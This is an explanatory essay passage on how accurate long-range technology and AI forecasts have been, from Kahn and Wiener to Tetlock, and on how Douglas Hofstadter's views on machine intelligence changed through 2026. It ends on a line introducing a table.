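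## How reliable are long-range technology forecasts in general?

Kurzweil's scores are hard to interpret without knowing how other forecasters have done. Researchers who checked technology forecasts made decades ahead have often found that between a third and a half came true, though one strict assessor scored several well-known futurists at 10 per cent or less. Forecasts about computers were more accurate than the rest, and the forecasters tended to be overconfident.

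### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous books of professional futurism. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, which did research for the US Air Force, before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The book lists 100 technical innovations that he and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century.

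Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel of eight experts had graded the list. They came from a range of scientific fields and marked each forecast independently. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, gives their scale:

1. A truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. A good prediction that came true.
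3. Something that might happen but hasn't yet.
4. Just wrong.
5. "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts straight to homes. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, and another about using nuclear explosives for mining.

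The pass mark is stricter than it looks, because a single doubter can make a forecast fail. If seven experts give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. A 1 from one of the seven would offset the 3, but experts gave a 1 only to forecasts they found remarkable, so a dull prediction that came true could fail where an exciting one would pass.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than about 50 per cent in any other field. If 20 of the 100 forecasts were in that field, only about 36 per cent of the other 80 were correct. He thinks forecasters did better there because people in 1967 could already see computers and communications getting steadily better and cheaper. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which produced new uses and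 kept the trend going.

Kurzweil also did best in this field, probably for the same reason. But a forecaster can't tell from a good cost trend what people will do with the cheaper product. In 1998 the British futurist Patrick Dixon noticed that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people bought mobile phones instead.

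Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. That statement can be read loosely, but they added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or a probability of 83 per cent. This implies that they thought each item on the first list was more than 83 per cent likely, yet fewer than half of those items happened. Muehlhauser considers this worse overconfidence than is typical of untrained people answering general-knowledge questions.

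He is more cautious about whether 45 per cent is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were.

### Three science-fiction writers

Lists of famous predictions tend to feature people who became famous by being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to avoid this by asking a research firm, Arb Research, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are known for their stories rather than their forecasting. Karnofsky was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

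Arb excluded the three men's fiction and gathered 475 files of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. Its scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky used only predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

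| Writer and type of prediction | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected cars to hover a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that people would be able to reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in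 another that medicine would have conquered it.

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and called the overall record "fine". *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) summarizes Arb's own view that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### Luu's objections

Dan Luu, the software engineer who gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, reached a much harsher conclusion about futurists. He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing his own targets, and marked their predictions exactly as written. He scored Dixon at 10 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

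Luu then looked for people who had done better. In 2004, the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about the software industry, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu scored him at four and a half out of nine. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets. Luu also admired memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives described where the internet was heading, though they gave too few dates for him to score. Luu chose this second group from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison.

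Luu's first disagreement with Karnofsky was about near misses. Karnofsky excluded both near misses and ambiguous cases from his percentages, whereas Luu would exclude only the ambiguous cases, because a near miss is still a miss. Across the three writers, Arb marked 171 predictions correct, 218 incorrect and 69 ambiguous or near misses. Excluding the last group gives a success rate of 44 per cent, and counting all of them as incorrect gives 37 per cent. Luu is right about the rule, but applying it lowers the overall success rate by at most seven percentage points.

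Luu's second, more serious objection is that some of the items Arb marked "unambiguously right" weren't predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable to enjoy. Another said that something "may well" happen, which nothing could prove false. If half of Arb's 171 correct predictions were like this, removing them and counting all the near misses as failures would cut the score to about 23 per cent. Luu thinks that even on a stricter count the three writers would still score well above the futurists he assessed.

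Luu also found that Karnofsky had misread the volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. The well-known figure of 12 per cent "true" is a share of all the ratings submitted, not of the 105 predictions, and the volunteers skipped different questions. Luu found only three predictions whose average rating rounds to "true", though this measure is a little unfair to Kurzweil because an average that high requires almost everyone to agree.

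Luu has the stronger case on how the predictions should be graded. But he was asking whether you could safely act on a futurist's prediction as written, and you clearly can't. Karnofsky was instead asking whether people who think about the distant future can say anything useful, and a few dozen difficult predictions that came true decades later suggest that some of them can. Karnofsky also fairly distinguishes overconfidence from ignorance. Forecasters who claim 90 per cent confidence and are right 45 per cent of the time look foolish, but the same predictions might have been quite valuable with honest odds.

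These scores lack a baseline, as Kurzweil's do, and Karnofsky admits that "fine" is his own judgement of how surprising the predictions were.

Karnofsky used the result to defend modern AI forecasts. If science-fiction writers did passably with little effort, he argued, researchers who spend thousands of hours on the question and state their probabilities should do better. Luu replied that effort doesn't help if the crucial number is still a guess. In one of the reports that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34 to 88 per cent, depending mostly on how much cheaper computing would get after 2025. Luu doubted that anyone without deep knowledge of chip design could estimate how far those costs would fall.

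### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied forecasts of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

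The predicted dates varied widely, with two forecasts often fifty years apart. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years after they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39 per cent) did so, and concluded that the experts' predictions did not visibly differ from the non-experts'.

That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" there. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared at least once in both the expert and non-expert groups, so the comparison was partly between predictions by the same people. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

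Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, and clear differences appeared.

| Group | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, and nobody yet knows which was closest. People who think human-level AI is near are more likely to take up a career building it, so the first group's optimism may have led them into the field rather than come from what they learned there. AI Impacts adds that publishers probably prefer exciting dates, and a survey from the early 1970s gives some support to this. Most of the computer scientists surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database counted the whole survey as one prediction, alongside those of individual enthusiasts who had announced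 much earlier dates.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions which had already failed were much like the ones still open. In both groups, forecasters favoured dates about 20 years away. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short horizons. A forecast made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was less than 42 years.

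Some people also suspect that forecasters predict the singularity will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes looked at people who predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers and found that their dates matched the years they would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

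Predictions of human-level AI don't follow the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, about 18 per cent would have done so by chance. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, people of thirty would put it about fifty years away and people of seventy about ten, so the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.017, practically zero.

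This doesn't rule out wishful thinking by some forecasters. Many expect AI within their lifetimes, but so would any young person who honestly thought it was 25 years away. Wishful thinking is more reasonable to suspect in forecasts of the singularity or of copying minds, which might save a person from death, than in forecasts of human-level AI, which might not.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a better reason to distrust these dates. Experts become good at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, as weather forecasters do, but people who predict human-level AI get no such feedback because it has never arrived. They also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a lot of ordinary hard work, from progress by insight. Project managers can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Forecasters who derive the date of AI from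 the growth of computing power treat it as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala thought they often fail to show that no new insight is needed.

### Experts over 5 years and over 25

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested expert forecasts since the 1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living made tens of thousands of forecasts. Many of the questions had three possible answers, such as up, down or no change. On average the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

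Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) then found an exception. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, they checked forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose forecasts about which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie because these rarely change.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* scores forecasters by AUC ("area under the curve"). For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that acquired them than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On 25-year forecasts, the hardest about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The specialists' lead grew as they looked further ahead. Borders were harder to predict, and even five-year forecasts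 about them scored only 0.86.

These scores are remarkable for forecasts over a quarter of a century, but they depend on a handful of events, because very few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988. An AUC also measures only how well a forecaster ranks countries by risk. A forecaster who gave North Korea a 4 per cent chance of getting the bomb and every other country 2 per cent would have ranked it perfectly but badly underestimated the danger.

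*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a reply to the study, points out that specialists had no advantage on the questions about borders, which made up more than half of the total. It suggests that anyone who follows the news can form a view about a border dispute, whereas nuclear weapons are a technical subject on which an ordinary well-informed person soon gets lost.

The reliability of a long-range forecast depends more on what is being predicted than on the number of years ahead. Some things stay predictable for decades because they hardly change, and others, like the price of computing, because they change at a steady rate. Forecasts of human-level AI have neither advantage, except to the extent that AI follows from computing power.

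### When forecasters expect too little

Most of the failures so far involve people who expected too much too soon. In recent years, though, good forecasters have often underestimated progress in AI.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI test scores for the following June. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best system to score 12.7 per cent, but it scored 50.3. On a broad exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was 67.5. But progress on making image-recognition programs harder to fool was a little slower than they had expected.

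Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which, according to its *About FRI*, assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about AI, nuclear risk and other long-term problems. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier contests. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts on AI at 8.6 per cent. Two systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across the four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts.

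Four questions is a small sample, and all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so the forecasters may have made the same mistake on each. But they did not correct it quickly. In a 2026 report on AI research, the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

These results don't vindicate long-range optimists like Kurzweil in general, because systems can reach a test score long before they are useful for the work the test is supposed to represent. But the results are another reason not to correct a forecaster's dates by simply adding ten years.

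### One year ahead

Technology forecasts often miss even when they look only a year ahead. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025.

That is 48 per cent if only full hits count, or 57 per cent if partial hits count as half. Leaving out the unclear cases, as Karnofsky does, would give 59 per cent, and counting every partial hit as a full hit would give 67 per cent. The report's writers grade the predictions themselves, though they publish a reason for each verdict. Their latest round, for the predictions made in 2025, had only 2 hits, with 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

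The strict score is almost the same as Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent for 33 years ahead. Forecasts don't stay equally accurate over three decades, so forecasters with a shorter deadline probably choose more specific targets. Benaich's report predicts things like the collapse of a particular takeover or the best model of the day passing a particular test. The report says, reasonably, that it could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Measuring how accuracy declines with time requires asking the same questions over different periods, as Tetlock and colleagues did.

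Many of State of AI Report's misses were errors of timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Its predictions about what companies would build and sell scored 75 per cent, with half marks for partial hits, compared with 38 per cent each for geopolitics and investment. Those last two categories had only four predictions each, so one more hit in either would have raised its score by 25 points.

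### What better forecasters have in common

Tetlock found that experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The big-idea experts did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence. Luu reached much the same conclusion by studying different forecasters. He had written nearly all of his study before reading Tetlock's work, so it is useful independent support, although he graded the predictions himself and knew who had made them. Kurzweil fits the pattern, since he did well on computers and badly on medicine and the economy.

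Better forecasters also give numerical probabilities and make fine distinctions between them. When researchers rounded the probabilities in large sets of forecasts about world politics to the few levels that words like "likely" and "very likely" represent, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The forecasters' original numbers therefore contained useful information that the words would have lost.

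The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. About an hour of training made their forecasts roughly 10 per cent more accurate, and working in teams also helped. Most people who reached the top group one year stayed there the next, so their results weren't just luck.

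The team also improved the group's average. According to Long Now's account of a talk by Tetlock, they gave more weight to the best forecasters and then pushed the combined forecast further from 50 per cent. This can make the forecast more accurate because forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds and each finds a different piece of evidence that makes an event twice as likely to happen as not. Each will say 67 per cent. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds, 2 × 2 × 2, and get eight to one, or 89 per cent. If all three people had read the same newspaper article, though, 67 per cent would still be the right answer.

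Knowledge of the subject has a mixed record. It improved forecasts about nuclear weapons and AI tests but not about borders. The executives Luu admired knew their industry extremely well, but so did Steve Ballmer, who said in 2007, as Microsoft's chief executive, that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Explicit models may also help. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models did better than expert judgement, but they had only five case studies, and Luu's complaint about guessed inputs still applies.

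The evidence is therefore quite strong for questions settled within about a year, which made up most of the tournament, but thin for forecasts decades ahead. Testing a method on ten-year forecasts takes ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, and many old predictions are too vague to use instead. There are also signs that skill doesn't carry over completely, since the superforecasters, who had the best general records, did worse than the experts at forecasting results on AI tests. The same 2022 tournament also collected forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so its first longer-range results are due in about four years.

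## What did Hofstadter object to, and why did he change his mind?

Douglas Hofstadter was among the experts who expected too little of AI. He always accepted that a machine could have a mind, but for most of his career he thought such a machine was centuries away. In 2023 he said publicly that progress had taken him completely by surprise. He never published a list of dated predictions, so nobody can give him a score like Kurzweil's. But he did publish claims about chess, music and translation, and we can compare all of them with what machines have since done.

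### A self made of loops

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter used the strange loop to explain how neurons can give rise to a self. Coy (2026), in *The Book That Changed How We Think About Thinking*, describes a strange loop as a path through the levels of a hierarchy that ends where it started. Escher's picture of two hands drawing each other is an example.

The most important example comes from the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 he found a way to code formulas of arithmetic as numbers, so that a formula about numbers could also be about formulas. He then constructed a formula that, when decoded, means that it has no proof. If arithmetic is free of contradictions, the formula has no proof, so it is true.

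Hofstadter thought brains do something similar. The brain sorts sensory input into what he called symbols, patterns that stand for things in the world. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a review of his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, explains that people have symbols for places and friends, and one for themselves. The self-symbol affects what a person does, and the results change the symbol. Hofstadter believes the sense of "I" comes from this feedback. In a review for IEEE Spectrum, Stephen Cass adds that it becomes pointless to ask whether the neurons or the symbols are in charge.

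This theory doesn't require living tissue, so a machine with the right pattern could be a self. Hofstadter (1981) wrote *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* as a dialogue. His own view was closer to that of Sandy, the philosophy student who defends machine thought, than to that of the physics student who complains that AI's advocates have far underestimated the human mind.

Hofstadter doubted that anyone could get impressive results by simple means. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he answered ten questions about the future of AI, including whether a chess program would ever beat everyone. He said no. Some programs might be able to beat anyone, but they would be generally intelligent programs that also played chess, and as temperamental as people. Offered a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter argued that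 real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", which means stepping back from a task to look at what one is doing.

He similarly predicted that a program would write beautiful music one day, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. To compose like Chopin or Bach, it would have to "wander around the world on its own" and feel every moment of its life. Asked about superintelligence, he said he didn't know and wasn't sure the idea made sense.

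### Deep Blue and Emmy

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It had no interest in poetry and couldn't get bored, so Hofstadter's prediction was wrong.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess by February 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

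The correction was reasonable, since nobody at IBM claimed that Deep Blue had general intelligence. But anyone who responds this way to every AI success can never be proved wrong. Hofstadter knew this danger, because *Gödel, Escher, Bach* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Deep Blue's success had also shown that Hofstadter couldn't reliably tell which tasks need a mind.

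Hofstadter had another reason to be unimpressed by Deep Blue. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says that it plays very good chess, but "so what?", because it reveals nothing about how people play. His own research aimed at programs that solve small problems the way people do. With his student Melanie Mitchell he built Copycat, which works on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to?" The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but z has none. Some people answer xya, but a more elegant answer is wyz, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of its beginning. Hofstadter thought this kind of flexible analogy was the core of intelligence, and that chess machines had bypassed it.

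Hofstadter found computer-composed music harder to dismiss. The composer David Cope had written a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or Emmy, which recombined patterns from a composer's works into new pieces in the same style. Hofstadter plays the piano and loves Chopin, and one of Emmy's imitation mazurkas moved him. In the late 1990s he toured giving a lecture at which a pianist played a little-known piece by Chopin and one by Emmy. At the Eastman School of Music in New York State, many of the trained musicians in the audience mistook Emmy's piece for Chopin's.

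Emmy had produced its music without ever wandering around the world, and Hofstadter listed what he feared this might mean: that Chopin was shallower than he had thought, that music was, or that the human mind was. None of these conclusions necessarily follows, because Emmy worked from Chopin's own music, and some of the feeling in its output may have come from him. Still, Hofstadter was now afraid that great art might be easy to mechanise, and he said so in public more than twenty years before ChatGPT.

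### The Stanford symposium of 2000

In books published in 1999, Kurzweil and Moravec each predicted that machines would surpass people within decades. Hofstadter responded by organising a public symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" In his announcement, he wrote that the books were "not the works of crackpots", though he found their scenarios surreal and often shocking.

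As Kurzweil likes to tell the story of this event, his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 caused such a stir that Stanford called together AI experts from around the world to examine it. They agreed that human-level AI would come, but thought it would take a hundred years instead of thirty. In some tellings, 80 per cent of them held this view.

What we know of the event from 2000 does not fit this story well. Hofstadter called the meeting, and the hundred years come from the title he chose. He invited eight speakers, and two of them were Kurzweil and Moravec themselves. The others were:

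- Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems
- Kevin Kelly, the writer who later argued with Kurzweil about the knee of the curve
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher
- Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations
- John Holland and John Koza, who both worked on computer programs that evolve

This group was not a sample of AI experts, and its members did not agree on a century. The programme consisted of short talks and a panel discussion, so it is unlikely to have produced a figure like 80 per cent. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* that same month, Joy accepted that computers would probably be powerful enough by 2030 for what Kurzweil and Moravec described, and the prospect frightened him.

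Kurzweil is right about the mood of the field. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked the audience when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent answered "never" and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. Kurzweil spoke at that conference too and may have merged the two events in his memory. The Dartmouth poll is better evidence than the Stanford event of how far he stood from his colleagues.

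Hofstadter left his own symposium worried. He later told Mitchell that the scenarios had terrified him even though he was very sceptical of them. He thought Kurzweil and Moravec might be wrong about the timing but right about everything else.

### What he held against the singularity writers

Hofstadter made his best-known criticism in a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*. He described Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as a bizarre mixture of solid ideas and crazy ones, and compared them to good food put through a blender with dog excrement. He said the good ideas were harder to separate from the bad because both men were clever. Kurzweil's 2005 book supports his criticism. It contains a chart of computing per dollar based on real prices and a chart of world-changing events that would point to the present whenever anyone drew it. Both have logarithmic axes and a line through the points,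 and an ordinary reader has no easy way to tell which one to believe.

In a 2005 chapter, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", he also objected that the singularity writers treated trends as laws. Moore's law describes what chipmakers have achieved so far, and nothing in physics guarantees that they will continue. Even if they do, faster chips would not necessarily bring anyone closer to understanding a mind.

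He was harsher about Kurzweil's motives. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) links to an interview in which he called Kurzweil terrified by his own mortality and said he thought Kurzweil's "desperate hopes seriously cloud his scientific objectivity". The suspicion is fair, since Kurzweil does hope to live long enough to avoid dying, but wanting a forecast to be right doesn't make it wrong.

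Kurzweil had a stake in AI arriving soon, but the same objection applies to Hofstadter, who wanted it to arrive late. In that interview he said he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come anywhere close to human intelligence in thirty years, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid".

Hofstadter called very little impossible, though it is easy to confuse what he didn't want with what he thought couldn't happen. The clearest case of something he did call impossible was a machine becoming chess champion without general intelligence, and he was wrong. He thought a real machine mind was possible but distant. He recalled in 2023 that when he first became interested in the subject, around 1960, he had expected it to take hundreds of years. In 2008 he still supposed it would happen eventually.

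Hofstadter did not want the future Kurzweil predicted. He said that a world with real AI would be "too alien" for him and that Kurzweil's singularity "certainly would spell the end of human life". He has never taken that back. In 2023 he changed his mind about how far off he thought that future was.

### Alarm at Google, dismissals in print

In 2014 Hofstadter and Mitchell visited Google's headquarters in California to talk with a group of its engineers. Mitchell describes the meeting in the opening chapter of her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). The engineers, many of whom had read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when they were young, expected encouragement. Hofstadter told them he was terrified by what they were doing.

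They were puzzled, Mitchell writes, because he wasn't worried about hostile machines or lost jobs. He told them about Deep Blue and Emmy. He was afraid that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce, and that what he most valued in people would prove to be a "bag of tricks". If a small chip could do what Chopin had done, he said, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. Google had hired Kurzweil less than two years earlier, and Hofstadter found it bewildering that people were rushing ahead so happily. (Mitchell took his words from an interview soon afterwards, which she says matched the content and tone of what he told the engineers.)

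In print, Hofstadter continued to point out how little the machines understood. For "The Shallowness of Google Translate", an article in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, he gave the program an English passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French, the word for "his" or "her" depends on the gender of the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean either. The program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the point of the sentence. A human translator would add a few words to say which car belonged to whom. Hofstadter concluded that the program translated without understanding language, much as Deep Blue had played chess without thinking about it.

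He also wrote that there was no fundamental reason why machines couldn't one day be creative, funny and frightened, and so translate admirably. He believed, or at least fervently hoped, that this was "still extremely far away". He expected it to cause a "soul-shattering upheaval" in his mental life if it happened.

Four years later Hofstadter wrote about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for *The Economist* in June 2022, he admitted that he had "never expected (or wished)" to see such accomplishments in his lifetime. But he was very sceptical that the program had any consciousness. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it nonsense questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they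 asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea.

Within a week, a writer on the LessWrong forum reran his questions after adding to the prompt that some might be nonsense, with examples of how to point this out. GPT-3 then caught most of them. Hofstadter's test had fairly shown that GPT-3 answered nonsense questions as if they made sense by default, but he drew too strong a conclusion in saying that it couldn't recognise them.

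### The summer of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In a podcast interview that June, Hofstadter said he had never imagined computers would rival human intelligence, at least not for a very long time. He now thought they might soon be far more intelligent than people, and that people might understand them no better than cockroaches understand us.

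When the interviewer asked what he meant by "soon", Hofstadter said he had no way of knowing, though part of him thought five years and part of him twenty. He said his core beliefs about chess, Go, translation and poetry had collapsed one after another, and that he thought about the prospect "practically all the time, every single day."

The interview reached a much wider audience on 13 July, when David Brooks wrote about Hofstadter's change of mind in *The New York Times* and quoted him as saying that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me". Five days earlier, however, Hofstadter had published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI", that read like his old criticism. A reader had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter found the result bland, false and nothing like his own writing. According to kwnorton's *Strange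 Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, he complained that such systems "glibly and slickly rehash words and phrases" and called them "repellent and threatening to humanity".

The two positions are compatible. Fake text can do great harm whether or not the system that produced it thinks, and a system can be glib today and still improve quickly. But people who read only the essay could easily have concluded that Hofstadter didn't take machine minds seriously, although the column showed that he now did.

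### What he has said since

The attention brought Hofstadter mail from people who believed they had awakened a conscious chatbot. *Digital minds in 2025 a year in review* lists him among the people who described this pattern of delusion that year. In a reply that Marcus reprints in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter said he had received dozens of such emails. Nearly all of them treated recursion, a theme of his own *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as a "holy grail". He thought the chatbots' speeches sounded like the many science-fiction stories about conscious robots that the models had been trained on. Being an "I", he thought, involves experience in the physical world, with suffering, humour and the fear of death.

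Hofstadter blamed the Eliza effect, people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent text, named after a simple chat program from the 1960s. He had experienced it himself in 1983 at the University of Kansas, when he held a long typed conversation with a group of students in another room, thinking they were a program called Nicolai.

The letter says that these chatbots showed no sign of real thought, but it doesn't rule out real thought in later ones. Hofstadter was still frightened in June 2025. Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked him whether a singularity, meaning an explosion of intelligence that will change everything, was approaching. Hofstadter called it "very possible" and compared AI developers to a driver who enters thick fog and accelerates for fun.

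He also told Horgan about an essay he wrote around 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?" It asks whether intelligent machines descended from ours would count as "us" in the way that great-great-grandchildren do. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and when he spoke to Horgan he was wondering about 2033.

In May 2026 he published "Is there an 'I' in AI?" in a journal of the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences. kwnorton, whose essay was written with AI assistance, quotes from it at length. His argument goes roughly as follows:

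1. If words behave in a system the way things behave in the world, the words refer to those things.
2. Words that refer to things mean something.
3. Where words have meaning, something is thinking.
4. Where there is thinking, there is consciousness and an "I".

For evidence, Hofstadter described asking a model how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. It gave a sensible order, which struck him as a stunning match with how the real world works. Then it claimed that the sharp tip of the upright nail would stop it from rolling off, which makes no sense. Mitchell got a model to suggest balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Hofstadter concluded that today's systems mean what they say to a limited degree, and that they already do something rather like passing the Turing test. He suspected that a machine with a real "I" would exist fairly soon, "perhaps even by 2033".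 (Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 the same stacking puzzle in 2023, so the example may say little about the models of 2026.)

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. A system that plans a stable stack has some grasp of eggs and bottles, but that doesn't show that it feels like anything to be that system. David Chalmers, a former student of Hofstadter's, is famous for arguing that no account of what a brain does explains why experience comes with it. Hofstadter disagrees. He thinks a sufficiently rich pattern of thought is consciousness, so he sees no place to draw a line and calls the whole thing a slippery slope. Readers who side with Chalmers can accept Hofstadter's first three steps without accepting the fourth.

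The table collects what Hofstadter has said about time.

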